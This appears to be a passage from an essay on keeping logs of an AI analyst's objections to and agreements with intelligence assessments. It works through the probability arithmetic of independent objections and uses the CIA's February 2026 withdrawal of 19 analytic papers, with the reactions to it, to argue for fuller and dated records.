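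How much several objections raise the chance of error depends on how independent they are. In the figures above, the AI analyst objected to 30 percent of the wrong assessments and 8.9 percent of the sound ones, so one objection multiplies the odds of error by 0.30/0.089, or about 3.35. Starting from odds of 100 to 1,900, that raises the chance of error to 15 percent. Three independent objections from models with this record would multiply the odds by 3.35 three times and raise the chance to about 66 percent. If the three models always object together, the second and third objections add nothing, and the chance stays at 15 percent.

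The investigator can use the assessments that held up to test whether the models make their mistakes independently. If they do, all three would object to only about one or two of 1,900 sound assessments. If the log has 100 such cases, the models share many of their mistakes, and she should treat a joint objection as little more evidence than a single one. For this check, the log must also record agreements, because she has to know when one model objected and the others did not.

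### Selective use and the CIA's withdrawn papers

An official can cite the 30 good warnings to blame the analysts, or the other 170 objections to argue for scrapping the AI analyst. Jervis observes that after the Iraq war both parties found it convenient to blame intelligence, the Republicans to protect the administration and the Democrats to explain why they had supported the invasion. A fair rule would require anyone who cites an entry in a post-mortem to give the full table for that subject and explain how they chose the case.

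The method of selecting analyses for review matters, as a CIA case from February 2026 shows. The agency retracted or revised 19 products that month for what it called bias and poor tradecraft. The CIA said that an internal review led by its deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion as the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, that the papers fell short. The agency released three of them in redacted form, on women's role in white extremist recruitment, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. According to The Federalist's *CIA yanks 19 docs compromised by leftist activism* (2026), a sympathetic account, the board audited 300 analyses, and the agency removed 17 and revised two. The article adds that it is unclear how the 300 were chosen.

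CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision and said he had been sending such reports back for years because they contained no intelligence. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's Democratic vice chairman, replied that intelligence professionals should make such judgments and that a board of political appointees appeared to be dictating which analysis was acceptable (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026).

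Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review the President's Daily Brief, read the three released papers and found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advocacy. In *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian, he argues that the agency has not made its case and that analysts will learn which conclusions bring punishment. His criticism is persuasive for those three papers on the public evidence, because the CIA's statement does not identify the faults in each one, but outsiders cannot judge the other 16.

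Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, defends the paper on extremist recruitment partly because it has "aged remarkably well". He points to Dallas Humber, an American propagandist and recruiter for a violent extremist network, who was sentenced to 30 years in prison in 2025. Her case supports the paper's accuracy, but it doesn't refute the CIA's accusation of bias and poor tradecraft, because biased and careful papers can both make right or wrong predictions.

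There is no public sign that an AI analyst reviewed any of the 19 papers. If one had, its entries should stay in the log with their original text, whatever happens to the published paper. The log should record the withdrawal in a new entry that names the official who ordered it, the standard the paper failed and the passage at fault. An investigator could then see whether the AI analyst had raised the same complaint about the draft.

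The AI analyst's agreements matter as much here as its objections. If it had checked the 2021 paper against the tradecraft standards and found no bias, that agreement would be evidence against the withdrawal. Curlee's proposed rule for preserving dissents should therefore cover agreements too. The retention periods proposed earlier would permanently preserve only the objections to a retracted paper, so they should be changed to preserve the agreements permanently as well.

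The agency may also ask an AI analyst to review old papers under new instructions. An official quoted in The Independent's *Trump’s CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports* said the CIA had "retooled" its training for analysts, and the agency could change an AI system's instructions just as easily. The log should record the date and instructions of the new review alongside any new objection. Otherwise, a reader might mistake a new objection to a 2021 paper for one the AI analyst made in 2021.

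Finally, "withdrawn" should be a separate outcome from "wrong". Suppose the agency withdraws 20 of the 1,900 assessments that held up, and the AI analyst had objected to ten of those 20. Counting all 20 as errors would raise the error rate among disputed papers from 15 to 20 percent, even though the agency has learned nothing new about whether the judgments were true.
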